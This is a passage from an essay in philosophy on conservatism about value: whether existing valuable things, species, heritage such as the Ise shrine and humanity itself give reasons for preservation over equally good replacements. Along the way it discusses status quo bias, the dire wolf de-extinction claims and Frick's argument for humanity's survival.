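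We might also prefer Gain because it gets better over time, while Loss gets worse. To rule this out, we can fill the empty half of each history with pleasant sensations that add exactly as much value as the painting does in the other half, so that the amount of value stays constant. In Loss, the sensations replace the painting at t, and in Gain the painting replaces the sensations. Pleasant sensations don't seem worth cherishing as individuals, so if we still prefer Gain, the likely explanation is that something worth cherishing ends only in Loss.

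O'Brien thinks the case also suggests a different explanation of judgements that seem conservative. We could hold that there is a reason against destroying valuable things but no positive reason to preserve them. This fits the two histories as well as conservatism does, because Loss contains a destruction and Gain doesn't.

The two explanations can have different implications in other cases. Suppose an old painting will slowly flake away unless somebody restores it, though nobody does anything to harm it. A conservative reason favours restoring it, but a reason only against destruction might not, depending on whether gradual decay counts as destruction. The same difficulty arises in the successor future, where humanity ends because the last generation has no children, and it isn't obvious that anyone has destroyed anything. A reason to continue humanity in that case has to be more than a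 reason against destruction in the ordinary sense.

*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post that defends utilitarianism, argues that if destruction is bad in itself, conservatives face a dilemma about how long it is bad for. Suppose the loss is bad only when it happens, and counts for −1,000 units. Then we should replace a child with another who would be happier by 1,500 units, which conservatives would probably want to reject. Suppose instead that the loss remains bad for as long as the original would have lasted. Now imagine that a modestly happy person who would otherwise live forever dies after 100 years and is replaced by someone slightly happier, who is replaced by someone happier still, and so on an enormous number of times. If every replacement makes things worse, a world full of extremely happy people ends up worse than one in which the first person lives forever.

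Conservatives can accept the result about the 1,500 units in principle, since their reason to preserve what exists can always be outweighed. If replacing a child seems wrong even for a gain of that size, either the reason to preserve people is stronger or parents have other reasons as well. The long series of replacements is more troubling, and it gives conservatives a reason not to count each loss as a permanent bad in the outcome, however long the original would have lasted.

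### Preferences that go round in a circle

Leaving the loss out of the outcome may produce preferences that are not transitive. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For example, three histories might each cover a period before t and an equal period after it. In history A, a statue worth 100 units per period stands throughout, totaling 200. In history B, the same statue stands until t, when a statue worth 110 replaces it, totaling 210. In history C, a third statue stands throughout, totaling 205.

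Suppose the conservative reason has a strength of 15 units, but applies only when a thing exists in both histories we are comparing and survives past t in just one of them. We should then prefer A to B, because B's extra 10 units don't justify losing the statue. The reason doesn't apply to comparisons with C, because the first statue never exists there. We should therefore prefer B (210 units) to C (205), and C to A (200). Together, these comparisons imply that we should prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

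We could break the circle by subtracting 15 from any history in which a valuable thing ceases to exist. History B would then score 195, and the order would be C, A, B. But this counts the loss as part of the outcome's value, which someone who maximises value could accept, so the preference would no longer be evidence for a conservative reason.

A better reply is that the conservative preference belongs to people living at t, while the first statue is standing. They can bring about A or B, but not C, which requires a different past. They never have to choose among all three, so their choices can't take them around the circle. This also fits Chappell's reading of Cohen. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* considers time travellers who could change the past so that something better was created in place of a thing we now cherish. Chappell suspected that Cohen would not object, because we should resist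 replacing things that exist, but this doesn't commit us to thinking that history would have been worse if others had existed instead.

However, this reply raises a problem. In Mirrored Histories, we compare whole histories as if from outside them. If conservative preferences belong only to people at particular times, the preference for Gain over Loss is less clearly one of them. The conservative may have to treat the case as evidence of what matters to us about continuing to exist, and then state the reason itself in terms of the choices people face.

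### Status quo bias and the reversal test

The other explanation that does without a conservative reason is status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the current state of affairs because it is the current one. In one experiment, two groups of students filled out a short questionnaire. Researchers paid each student in one group with a decorated mug and each student in the other with a large Swiss chocolate bar. The students could then swap their item for the other one by holding up a card that said "Trade", but about 90% kept what they had.

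If the groups were the same size and the gift students received did not affect their tastes, about half of all students should have wanted to trade, whichever gift was more popular. For example, if 70% of people preferred mugs, 30% of the students with mugs and 70% of the students with chocolate would have traded. A few students may have been indifferent and not bothered to hold up the card, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

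Nobody thinks that a mug acquired minutes ago is worth cherishing, so the experiment suggests that people are reluctant to make exchanges even where Cohen would see no conservative reason. *Against Conservatism About Value* uses this in a debunking argument, which holds that we would have a belief whether or not it was true. Because people have status quo bias, we should expect them to find conservatism about value plausible even if it is false, so the fact that they do is weak evidence for it.

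The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect the bias in cases where something can vary by degrees, such as lifespan or intelligence. *Reversal test*, a page on the forum LessWrong, applies it to lifespan. If people think longer lives would be bad, we should ask whether they think shorter lives would be good. If they reject both changes, they must think the current lifespan is about the best one.

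It would be a surprising coincidence if the current human lifespan were a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Lifespan could take many values, and only a few of them can be local optima. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people who reject both a longer and a shorter lifespan need to give a good reason for thinking that the current one is among those few. They accept that such reasons often exist, so rejecting both changes doesn't prove that somebody is biased.

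Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their account of the test and say more clearly what people must prove to pass it. Clarke also thinks that they overlook a way to pass and that the test suits fewer cases than they believe.

The reversal test is hard to apply to some cases, including Cohen's examples. An opponent of longer lives who says the present lifespan is best is making a claim about value, and under the reversal test they must defend it. Cohen claims only that there is a reason to refuse even a change that would improve All Souls, not that it is the best possible college. He wrote in a footnote that the test did not apply to his argument, because Bostrom and Ord had considered only whether the consequences of a change would be good.

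We can still devise a reversal test for Cohen. Suppose the swap has already happened, and ask the conservative whether we should now swap back. Someone who merely liked the old thing better would say yes. Cohen's principle is to keep whichever thing we now have, so he would oppose both the original swap and the swap back. His view is therefore consistent, but that doesn't answer the debunking argument, because someone with pure status quo bias would give the same answers. The test can show that somebody has mistaken a preference for the familiar for a judgement about what is best, but not whether a preference for existing things is justified when the person admits that something else would be better.

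The reversal test applies directly to people who oppose raising human intelligence because they think the present level is ideal. Others oppose it because they want to preserve something valuable about human beings as they are. They can admit that greater intelligence would be better, but they must then say what the valuable thing is and why raising intelligence would end it.

### Whether a bias towards the status quo can be rational

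In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Nebel questions the assumption that status quo bias is always irrational. The article opens with Coca-Cola's 1985 decision to replace its classic formula with the sweeter New Coke. Many customers wanted the old drink back, and the company soon resumed selling it. An economist might conclude that these customers were irrational if they had preferred the new drink in blind tastings.

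Nebel considers two types of theory about when preferences are rational. According to subjective theories, this depends on a person's own attitudes, such as whether her preferences are consistent with each other. Nebel argues that such theories give no plausible grounds for calling status quo bias irrational. A student who would keep whichever she was given, the mug or the chocolate, seems inconsistent only if we assume that she cares about nothing except which object she ends up with. She may also care about keeping what she has, which would make her two preferences consistent.

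Objective theories hold that some things are worth preferring whatever we want. Nebel discusses one such theory, conservatism about value, on which a bias towards existing valuable things is rational. If it is true, people who resist replacing a valuable thing are responding to a real reason. Nebel thinks this would make sense of some attractive parts of ordinary morality and might justify status quo bias in some cases. It would still do little to justify the preference of the students with the mugs, since their gifts had mainly instrumental value.

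Nebel justifies the bias by assuming that there are conservative reasons, so this defence can't be an independent argument for conservatism. A critic who calls the preference for a valuable existing thing a mere bias must also assume something in dispute, that the thing's existence gives us no reason to prefer it. The psychological evidence gives us reason to trust the conservative's intuitions less, but it doesn't show that the conservative thesis is false. How much less we should trust them depends on whether they appear only where a conservative reason would apply.

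### Experiments on existence and copies

Psychologists have studied preferences closer to the ones in Cohen's examples. In *The Existence Bias* (2009), Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall reported a series of studies in which people treated something's existence as evidence that it is good. Participants judged a state of affairs more favourably when they believed it already existed than when they believed it was an alternative. They also found a visual form more attractive when the researchers described it as more common.

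These results connect the two explanations of the conservative preference. If people overestimate how good a thing is because it exists, they may see hidden value in the original that isn't there. They would then reject a swap because they didn't believe the replacement was better, even after being told it was. Sass raises the same doubt about the two buildings. The doubt applies less easily to Mirrored Histories, because both histories contain the same object and neither is presented as the actual one.

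In *Art and Authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom report five experiments in which participants read about an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and a perfect duplicate of it. They varied the type of object and how the original and the duplicate had been made. They found that people value an original artwork largely because they see it as the product of a unique creative performance and because the artist touched it.

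Bruce Hood and Bloom's *Children Prefer Certain Individuals over Perfect Duplicates* (2008) reported a similar finding in young children. They used a conjuring trick to convince children that a machine could copy objects exactly. Children were less willing to accept a copy of an object they were attached to, such as a blanket or soft toy they slept with, than a copy of an ordinary favourite toy. In a second study, children often valued an object more than its copy when they believed it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II, but showed no such preference for a valuable object without this connection.

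Both sets of findings support the idea that people care about particular things and not only about their visible qualities. They give less support to conservatism. The original and the copy both exist when participants judge them, so the preference can't be for what exists over what is merely possible. Newman and Bloom's participants were responding to how a thing was made, and the children Hood and Bloom tested were responding to who had owned it or to their own attachment. Sass's consequentialist would count such a history as extra value, and the children's attachment to a blanket is an example of what Cohen called personal valuing. To test for particular valuing, researchers would have to use things that participants have no connection to, tell them that the possible replacement is slightly better, and check that they believe it.

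In Chappell's report of the 2008 workshop, one participant pointed out that we feel no pull to cherish valuable things so far away that no signal could ever pass between them and us. If we learned that God had replaced one with something better, we wouldn't regret it. This suggests that our intuitions depend on some connection with a thing and not just on its existence. But Chappell imagined an Antarctic lake, frozen over for thousands of years, whose unusual organisms we could make even more interesting with radiation. Doing so seems repugnant, although nobody had any connection with the lake before. Perhaps our interference creates the connection, since it seems less bad for God to alter the lake before anyone discovers it.

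Chappell reports that Peter Singer suspected such intuitions reveal only contingent human biases. Even if he is right about their origin, it doesn't follow that we should try to get rid of them. Quigley observes that explaining a disposition doesn't justify it, and that someone who wants to maximise value might think we should train ourselves out of it. Quigley justifies the disposition by appealing to contentment, which comes largely from not making comparisons. Someone who thought "I'd better turn down this improvement, or I'll make myself unhappy" would already have lost most of the benefit. So a disposition can be worth having even if it doesn't respond to a reason in the thing itself. That may justify a person's loyalty to a home or a marriage, but it gives an impartial observer no reason to favour the human future.

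To give the observer such a reason, the conservative has to identify what makes the thing worth keeping. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes that certain properties of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly warrant conserving it, and that only one sub-type of value is involved. The proposal is meant to bypass status quo bias instead of defending it. A critic could no longer dismiss the reason as a preference for whatever exists, because it would not apply to a thing without the relevant properties, however long that thing had existed.

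## What species and heritage conservation show

Conservationists put a great deal of money and work into preserving particular species, buildings and works of art, so we can look to their practice for properties that make a thing worth keeping. Frick draws on this practice in his case for preserving humanity. As the philosopher Fanciullo explains, Frick thinks that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures are, and that anyone who responds properly to this value will be disposed to ensure humanity's survival. How far the comparison supports his case depends on why we protect species and old buildings, and on whether we would accept equally good replacements.

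### Rolston's case for duties to species

In *Duties to endangered species* (1985), the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III argued that we have duties to species themselves. He was objecting to the usual view that we have duties only to other people, and that species matter because they are useful to people, whether as resources, as rivets that help hold an ecosystem together, or as a Rosetta stone for natural history. On that view, we would have no reason to save a species that had no such use.

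Rolston describes a species as a form of life that each organism inherits and passes on, and that changes over the generations. Every wolf alive today will be dead within a few decades, but other wolves will normally take their place. Extinction ends this replacement. Rolston therefore thinks that people who cause an extinction do a wrong beyond killing the animals, because they stop a historical flow of life.

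This argument works only if species are real, rather than a convenient way of dividing up nature, like lines of latitude. Rolston considers the Mexican duck, which lost its place on the US endangered species list after ornithologists decided it was only a type of mallard. It would be odd if their decision had ended a duty. (In 2020 American ornithologists decided that it was a separate species.) Rolston doesn't believe in duties to a genus or a family, which he regards as mere groupings, but he thinks species exist in nature as living historical forms. The duck's case shows only that some species have unclear boundaries, and something can be real without clear boundaries, as a river is even if nobody can say exactly where it becomes the sea.

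Rolston's view has the structure conservatism about value needs, since it gives us a reason to let existing forms of life continue but no reason to design new ones. It also suggests that transformation is less bad than replacement. A lineage continues when one species slowly evolves into another, but it ends when a species dies out, even if an equally remarkable species moves into the habitat.

### Diversity, interests and human benefit

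The philosopher Ben Bradley, in *The Value of Endangered Species* (2001), contrasts conservationists, who want to keep species because they are useful to people, with preservationists, who think species are worth keeping for their own sake. Bradley himself appeals to contributory value, the value a part adds to a whole. Suppose an island has 500 finches and 10 parrots. Losing 10 finches would leave two kinds of bird, while losing the 10 parrots would leave one. If a varied whole is better than a uniform one, the parrots contribute more than the same number of finches, which would explain why we worry more about rare species than common ones.

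However, contributory value doesn't support conservatism. If a new bird species just as different from the finches replaced the parrots, the island would be as varied as before. Similarly, successors could add as much variety to the world as humanity does, so someone who cared only about variety would have no reason to prefer either future.

Rarity can also affect the value of an individual animal. *Rarity and endangerment* discusses endlings, the last members of their species. It argues that a sentient endling can be more valuable than it would be if others of its kind were alive, because very little of its lifeworld, the world as it experiences it, survives its death. On this view, the value lies in the organism rather than the species. If the same view were applied to humanity, the loss would depend on how closely the successors' experience resembled ours.

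Others are more sceptical about whether a species can matter apart from its members. Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, criticise Lawrence Johnson's argument that *Homo sapiens* has interests of its own, beyond those of individual people, and that we ought to care about them. They grant Johnson that a species is an individual. On this view, which many philosophers of biology accept, the grey wolf is a single thing spread across space and time, with particular wolves as its parts. But being an individual is not enough to have interests, since a Styrofoam cup is also an individual with parts and has none.

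Johnson answers that a species, unlike a cup, is alive. Sandler and Crane reply that a species is much less cohesive than an organism and can evolve in indefinitely many directions, so it is hard to say what would be good for it. They can find only that a species does well by lasting a long time, having a large population and adapting to changes. These differ from the things that make life go well for its members. A wolf needs a pack and an uninjured body, but these needs don't apply to the species *Canis lupus*, which has no body and doesn't live in a pack.

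Sandler and Crane argue that even if a species had interests, it wouldn't follow that we should care about them. We can agree that an oak tree has interests and still ask why they should concern us. And if being a living species were enough to matter, the bacterium *E. coli* would matter as much as *Homo sapiens*. Concern for *Homo sapiens* also wouldn't necessarily include concern for each future person, just as caring about a friend doesn't mean caring about each cell that will make up the friend's body in ten years.

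These objections are powerful against the idea that extinction wrongs a species in the way that killing wrongs a person, but weaker against conservatism about value. Diana's dress has no interests either, yet people can have a reason to preserve it. Cohen and Frick's argument requires that a species be worth keeping, which can be true even if extinction isn't bad for the species.

People who think only individual organisms and human interests count can still support most conservation, since extinctions usually involve the deaths of many animals and deprive people of something they could have used or enjoyed. American law mostly gives reasons of this sort. Rolston (1994) points out in *Creation* that the Endangered Species Act of 1973 lists the aesthetic, scientific and other values that species have "to the Nation and its people". The law has sometimes gone further in practice. In 1978 the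 US Supreme Court stopped work on a nearly finished dam in Tennessee that threatened a small fish called the snail darter. In a 1995 article on duties to endangered species, Rolston cites the Court's finding that Congress intended such species to have the highest priority, but notes that Congress has never said people have duties to them.

Support for conservation is therefore weak evidence of a conservative reason, because an extinction hardly ever brings an equally valuable species into existence. To find out what people care about, we would have to ask them about a case where a harmless new beetle would displace an existing one that was equally beautiful, distinctive and useful to its ecosystem. Rolston's view gives us a reason to protect the existing beetle, while someone who cares only about variety or human benefit has no reason to object to the change. Many naturalists would probably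 agree with Rolston, but we can't infer that from donations to save whales and tigers.

### Dworkin on what we want more of

Someone can want to save the blue whale without wanting there to be as many species as possible. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explains this attitude by distinguishing two kinds of value. Some things, such as knowledge, are incrementally valuable, meaning that we want more of them however much we already have. Others are sacred, or inviolable, meaning that we must not destroy them once they exist, though we need not want more of them. Dworkin did not wish that Tintoretto had painted more pictures, but he would have been appalled if someone had deliberately destroyed one. A thing can be valuable in both ways. Dworkin thought, for example, that even people who want a smaller population would not want fewer Leonardos.

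Dworkin (1993) argues in *Life's Dominion* that most people regard human life as sacred but not as incrementally good. If a death were bad only because of the years of life lost, we would have as much reason to grieve over contraception as over an early death, since both mean that less life is lived. Dworkin thinks an early death is bad because it frustrates an investment that nature and people have already made in a life. Nobody has invested anything in a life that never begins, so its absence frustrates no investment. An adolescent's death seems worse to most of us than an infant's because the adolescent has plans and attachments and has received years of care. Dworkin describes the tragedy of a death as rising from birth to late childhood or adolescence, staying level until at least early middle age, and falling towards extreme old age.

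This is a conservative pattern of concern, and the waste of past work explains it. If someone destroys one painting to make another, the work that went into the first is still wasted, however much goes into the second. The pattern also fits Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's pluralism, which holds that wanting more of something is not always the right response to its value.

Dworkin also explains why people care about the survival of the human species. They see humanity as the highest achievement of God or evolution, and they know that all knowledge, art and culture would disappear without it. In the successor future, knowledge, art and culture could survive, because successors could look after our libraries and museums and write books of their own. The successors might also be as great an achievement as we are. If we had designed them, they would be products of human creativity, and once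 they existed, Dworkin's reasons for protecting things would apply to them too.

The remaining idea is frustrated investment. Earlier generations built institutions and began projects that they expected later people to continue, and an early end to humanity would frustrate some of those hopes. But Dworkin thinks the frustration is smaller once an investment has been substantially realized, and it is hard to say whether humanity is more like an adolescent or an old man, because it has no known normal lifespan, as a person does, against which to judge its end as early or late.

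In *The Sanctity of Human Life*, the legal scholar Rakowski doubts that comparisons with art, cultures and species explain how people value a developing human life. Rakowski thinks that most people troubled by abortion for non-religious reasons believe a fetus has a moral claim of its own, similar to a person's right to live, because of what it could become. If so, much of our horror at the loss of human lives comes from respect for individuals and is little evidence of the value of humanity as a whole. Nobody violates anyone's rights in the successor future, so the comparison with art has to support preserving humanity without relying on that respect.

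### Matthes's objection to Cohen

In *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, Matthes (2013) argues that the common description of historical objects as irreplaceable mistakes why we value them. If so, heritage may not supply what conservatives need. Matthes counts something as irreplaceable, in the sense that matters, if no plausible substitute would be valuable in the same way. Having a unique history isn't enough, because everything has one. For example, nobody cares about a piece of lint that escaped the Great Fire of London, even though no other piece of lint shares its history.

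Matthes objects that Cohen does not explain why we should be reluctant to replace particular valuable things. Cohen says that a thing with intrinsic value also matters as the bearer of that value. But an umbrella is also a particular thing, and it bears instrumental value. If Cohen excludes umbrellas only because we are happy to replace them, he has assumed what he set out to explain.

The account also seems to cover the wrong things. If a child steals a bunch of beautiful flowers you picked in a field full of them, you can pick another bunch and regret nothing, even though the beauty of the flowers is intrinsic. A woman may treasure an ugly bracelet because a friend gave it to her, and ancient artefacts may be hard to replace because of where they come from, though the value of these things is not intrinsic.

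Nebel states a version of Cohen's view in terms of final value, and the objection about the bracelet and the artefacts fails against that version. Cohen can also answer the objection about the umbrella, because his argument begins with what is worth cherishing, and something useful only for keeping off the rain is not worth cherishing. The flowers are a harder case, much like Nebel's sandcastles.

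Matthes distinguishes whether we should accept a substitute from whether it would be bad to destroy the original. Two prints from the same Andy Warhol series may be valuable in exactly the same way, so a collector should be willing to exchange one for the other, yet it could be very bad to burn one. This distinction leaves some room for Cohen's view, because he was mainly concerned with destroying one thing to make another. But it doesn't give him an argument, since anyone who adds up value will agree that burning a Warhol reduces the total.

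Matthes's own explanation is that historical objects connect us with a past we can't visit. The desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence was there at the time, and no new desk can have that property. But several objects can share the property that matters. If a collector only wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played, any of his guitars will do, whereas a collector who wants the one he played at Woodstock has far less choice. And the last umbrella in the world would be irreplaceable if nobody could make another, but it would still be just a tool. Matthes concludes that historical value and irreplaceability often occur together, but that an object can have one without the other.

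The same reasoning applies to species. Matthes suggests that organisms of one species may all be valuable in the same way as far as their evolutionary history goes. If we can save either four closely related species that share most of their history or one species with a long separate lineage, saving the one may preserve more distinctive history, even though fewer species survive. Humanity would not rank especially high by this measure, so if its history is exceptional, that is because of what people did. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly 6 or 7 million years ago, while the tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand, has been separate from its nearest living relatives for about 250 million years.

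Successors could not acquire that history by being like us. But they could have a connection with it, in Matthes's sense, if they kept the things we left behind. They might visit Lascaux much as we visit museums to see Neanderthal tools. So the value of a connection with the human past gives us a reason to preserve its remains, but not obviously a reason to preserve humanity.

### Perfect copies and the Ise shrine

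The forger Han van Meegeren sold his own paintings as Vermeers. Even if he had copied a Vermeer exactly, his painting would not have been by Vermeer, and Matthes observes that this matters if we are valuing it as a Vermeer. The participants in the experiments on duplicates seem to have reasoned similarly. Matthes then imagines a world in which objects sometimes split in two like cells. You are holding your grandfather's ring when it becomes two rings, each with an equal claim to his history. You would have no basis for preferring one, but you would still value both because he wore the ring. A perfect copy normally can't replace the original because it lacks the original's history, but in this case both rings have that history.

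The Ise Grand Shrine in Japan is a test case for whether the right history requires the same material. Its main sanctuaries each have two adjoining plots. Every 20 years, carpenters use fresh cypress to build a new sanctuary to the same design on the empty plot. At the shrine of the sun goddess Amaterasu, priests then carry the sacred mirror into the new building at night, and workers later take the old one down. Craftspeople also make new versions of the garments and treasures inside. The first rebuilding took place in 690 and the sixty-second in 2013, with the next due in 2033. The main break came in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when civil wars interrupted the cycle for more than a hundred years.

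Ise seems to be a counterexample to Cohen. Each time, people take down a beautiful building and replace it with an equally good one, although under the rule with a margin they should keep the old one. Yet the rebuilding doesn't seem disrespectful to the shrine. The obvious reply is that people cherish the shrine itself, which has existed for more than 1,300 years, and that each building is a stage in its history. Preserving the 2013 building behind glass and ending the cycle would lose much of what people value, even though the wood would survive.

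This reply needs a limit, or anyone could describe a replacement as a renewal. The town in the earlier example could demolish its concert hall, build a different one and claim that "the hall" had survived. At Ise, the new building serves the same purpose as the old one and houses the same mirror, and its carpenters learned their trade from people who worked on earlier rebuildings. The shrine has also been renewed in this way almost from the start. A plank-for-plank copy of the sanctuary in a theme park on another continent would have none of this continuity.

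Heritage experts have come to accept that authenticity need not lie in material. The Nara Document on Authenticity, produced by an international conference in Japan in 1994, allows judgements of authenticity to draw on use, tradition, technique and setting as well as on form and substance. Matthes's idea of a connection with the past can accommodate this too, though in a different way from Jefferson's desk. The cypress beams at Ise were not there in 690, so visitors connect with the past through a practice that people have handed down.

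The shrine at Ise and a species, as Rolston describes it, both persist while all their parts change. A species continues through descent, so a wolf has to descend from wolves. The shrine continues through teaching, and its carpenters can teach anyone willing to learn. If humanity is like a species, beings that do not descend from us can't continue it. If it is more like a tradition, successors we taught might count as its next stage, and the successor future might not be a pure replacement.

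### The animals presented as dire wolves

Dire wolves lived in the Americas until about 12,000 years ago. On April 7, 2025, Colossal Biosciences, a company in Texas, announced that it had brought them back, and presented three white pups called Romulus, Remus and Khaleesi.

Scientific American reported that Colossal's scientists had read ancient DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull. According to Lab Online's *Colossal announces 'de-extinction' of the dire wolf*, they used this DNA to choose 20 edits at 14 places in the grey wolf genome, intended to change size, musculature, and coat colour, texture, length and pattern. They made the edits in cells taken from grey wolf blood. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* explains that they then put the edited DNA into grey wolf egg cells and transferred the embryos to a domestic dog.

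Colossal says that dire wolves and grey wolves share 99.5% of their DNA. A palaeogeneticist quoted by Live Science put the remaining differences at 12,235,000, so the company made about one edit for every 600,000 differences. Many of those differences probably have little effect on the animal, but the ratio gives some idea of how much of the grey wolf remains. Colossal's own research also suggests that the resemblance between the two species is misleading. In a preliminary paper described by National Geographic, its team traced dire wolves to interbreeding between two older lineages about 4.5 million years ago, and concluded that they were not just an ancient version of today's grey wolves.

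The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, the main international body of experts on wild dogs and wolves, concluded in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) that the three animals were neither dire wolves nor proxies, which are stand-ins that conservationists might create for an extinct species. The group found no evidence that the pups both differed from grey wolves and resembled dire wolves in their observable traits, and said that little is known about how dire wolves behaved. It added that the mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are extinct, and that grey wolves now fill the niche. The zoologist Philip Seddon, who chaired the working group that wrote the IUCN's principles on proxies, told the Science Media Centre in New Zealand that extinction is still permanent.

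Colossal disagreed, and its *IUCN SSC Alignment* calls the pups "proxy dire wolves" and argues that the project helps living species, citing four critically endangered red wolves born by the same methods. Beth Shapiro, the company's chief scientist, agreed that the animals were grey wolves with 20 edits, but defended the name because they look like dire wolves. Live Science reports that she was defining species by appearance, while most scientists define them by interbreeding.

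Rolston, Sandler and Crane think a species is a historical individual, in which case similarity alone can never restore it. If a species were just a type of animal, any creature of the right type would restore it, and the only problem with the pups would be that they are not similar enough. If a future laboratory made all 12 million changes, the resulting animals would carry a dire wolf's genome, copied from the remains of real dire wolves. That is a closer connection than van Meegeren's paintings had with Vermeer. But no dire wolf would have given birth to them or raised them, and unlike the carpenters at Ise, they would have nobody to learn from. I would call them a new population modelled on the old species. Others may think the copied genome is enough for the lineage to resume after a long gap, as the rebuilding at Ise did.

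### Where humanity resembles these cases and where it differs

Like a species or the Ise shrine, humanity lasts while its members change. Almost everyone alive today will be dead in 120 years, but humanity will still exist if enough people have children. It could therefore have value of its own, apart from the value of the people who belong to it at any one time. We can also want humanity to continue without wanting it to be larger, which is how Dworkin thinks we value sacred things, whereas we want more knowledge. Humanity's past, like that of Jefferson's desk, cannot be manufactured. If humanity died out and successors later built human bodies from our stored genomes, they would face the same question as the makers of a perfect dire wolf.

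Unlike people who want to save another species, people who want to save humanity belong to it, so they may simply be taking their own side. We have little to gain from saving the snail darter, which is some evidence that we are responding to a value in the fish when we want to save it. Heritage is an intermediate case, because people often work hardest to preserve their own language or temples. But outsiders frequently value those things too, and we can check our judgement against theirs. We can't do this for humanity, because there are no outsiders to ask.

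Another difference is that human beings have rights. Conservationists shoot feral goats on islands to save rare plants, and in 1987 they captured the last wild California condors for a breeding programme. Nobody may treat people in these ways for the sake of the species. In the successor future, a reason to preserve humanity would not entitle anyone to force the last generation to have children. Matthes quotes Harold Nicolson, an English writer, who said in 1944 that he would let his sons die to save St Mark's in Venice, because the irreplaceable matters more than the replaceable. Few of us would agree, and a conservative about humanity has even less reason to, because the sons Nicolson was willing to sacrifice were part of humanity.

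Finally, much conservation serves human interests. Forests supply timber and clean water, tourists enjoy cathedrals, and the connection with the past that Matthes describes benefits the people who have it. The equal totals of the two futures already include all these benefits, so conservation supports preferring the human future only if it reflects a concern that would remain without them. Rolston's view of species expresses such a concern, and so does Dworkin's reaction to the destruction of a painting he may never have wanted to see.

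## The argument that humanity itself is worth preserving

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two explanations of why we should try to ensure humanity's long-term survival. One appeals to the happy lives that future people would lead. The other, which Frick favours, appeals to the final value of humanity itself, and so depends on a concern for humanity that would remain if we set aside everything it does for people's happiness.

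### The premises of Frick's argument

The appeal to final value has four steps:

1. Humanity has final value.
2. Responding properly to a thing's final value normally includes caring that the thing survives.
3. Humanity survives only if each generation brings up another.
4. So each generation collectively has a pro tanto reason to sustain humanity.

Premise 1 is about humanity as a whole, not each person in it. Frick points to humanity's capacities for language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. Some of these belong to individuals, but nobody has a language alone, and a science or a musical tradition takes many people over several generations. Finneron-Burns quotes Toby Ord, who similarly holds that humanity is more remarkable than the individual human because cooperation let people form something greater than themselves.

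The word "normally" in premise 2 leaves room for things like bonfires and shooting stars, which we can value without wanting them to last. The premise is plausible for many other things. If someone says she treasures the Cornish language but doesn't mind hearing that its last speakers have stopped teaching it to children, it is hard to believe her. Nebel's objection to Cohen still applies, since a person can care about one of Diana's dresses and be content to exchange it, but a language seems a better comparison for humanity than a dress.

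The conclusion concerns generations because no individual can sustain humanity, and no couple endangers it by remaining childless. A generation of eight billion can sustain humanity even if a great many of its members never have children. Each person's share may be no more than helping to pay for the schools and clinics that other people's children need. In the successor future, each member of the last generation is free not to have children, but together they fail to sustain humanity, which they had reason to do.

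Frick's reason for preserving humanity, its final value, is impersonal. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute his view that the loss of future happy lives would play no part in making extinction wrong. They discuss T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Scanlon counts only individuals' own reasons as grounds for rejection, so a complaint on behalf of possible people would have to rest on the value their lives would have for them. This restriction also excludes impersonal values such as the final value of humanity. If Scanlon is right about wrongness, Frick's argument doesn't show that ending humanity gently would wrong anybody. It could still show that there is a reason not to do so, just as there is a reason not to burn a painting that nobody owns or will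 ever see.

### A longer future without a larger population

The rival explanation starts from the claim that, other things being equal, we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. If humanity ended sooner, there would be fewer such lives, so we have reason to postpone its end. Many philosophers reject the first claim because they think we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people, a view known as the intuition of neutrality. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton mentions another common objection, that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia if enough people lived in it.

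John Broome argues that neutrality about adding people has an unacceptable consequence. Suppose that in outcome X, Ann exists with a well-being of 10. In Y, Ann still has 10, and Ben exists too, with 3. In Z, Ann has 9 and Ben has 8. If adding Ben is neutral, Y isn't worse than X. Z is better than Y, because Ben gains much more than Ann loses. Z therefore isn't worse than X either. If it were, Y would be too, because Y is worse than Z. But Z differs from X only in that Ann is worse off and Ben exists, and a bad change together with a neutral one should make things worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because adding Ben offsets Ann's loss even though it is supposed to be neutral.

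Frick discusses the greediness objection at length, but his argument doesn't depend on answering it. None of the four steps concerns whether adding happy people is good, so one could accept both explanations.

If all that matters is how many happy lives there are, it makes no difference whether trillions of people live at once and then die out, or the same number live one generation after another for a very long time. Frick's reason for preserving humanity favours the longer history, but it favours a larger population at any one time only where more people would help humanity to survive or flourish.

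### Rhinos now and jazz in the sixteenth century

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argued that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when humanity ends. He asked those who disagree why, if rhinos are so valuable that we should want them to exist in later centuries as well as this one, we shouldn't also want there to be more of them now. Spreading a good thing across time seems no better than having more of it at once.

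Frick replies that we can cherish, protect, respect or savour a thing without wanting more instances of it, which is also how Dworkin thinks we value sacred things. The history of the southern white rhino fits Frick's reply quite well. Around 1900 fewer than a hundred were left, and anyone who cared about them wanted more, because so few might not survive. There are now roughly 16,000, and a person who wants them to survive need not also want 160,000.

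Lenman also asks whether, if it would be bad for jazz to die out, we should regret that there was no jazz in the sixteenth century. An earlier start would have made its history longer, just as a later end would, yet hardly anyone feels this regret. The Roman poet Lucretius argued similarly that since the ages before our birth don't trouble us, the ages after our death shouldn't either.

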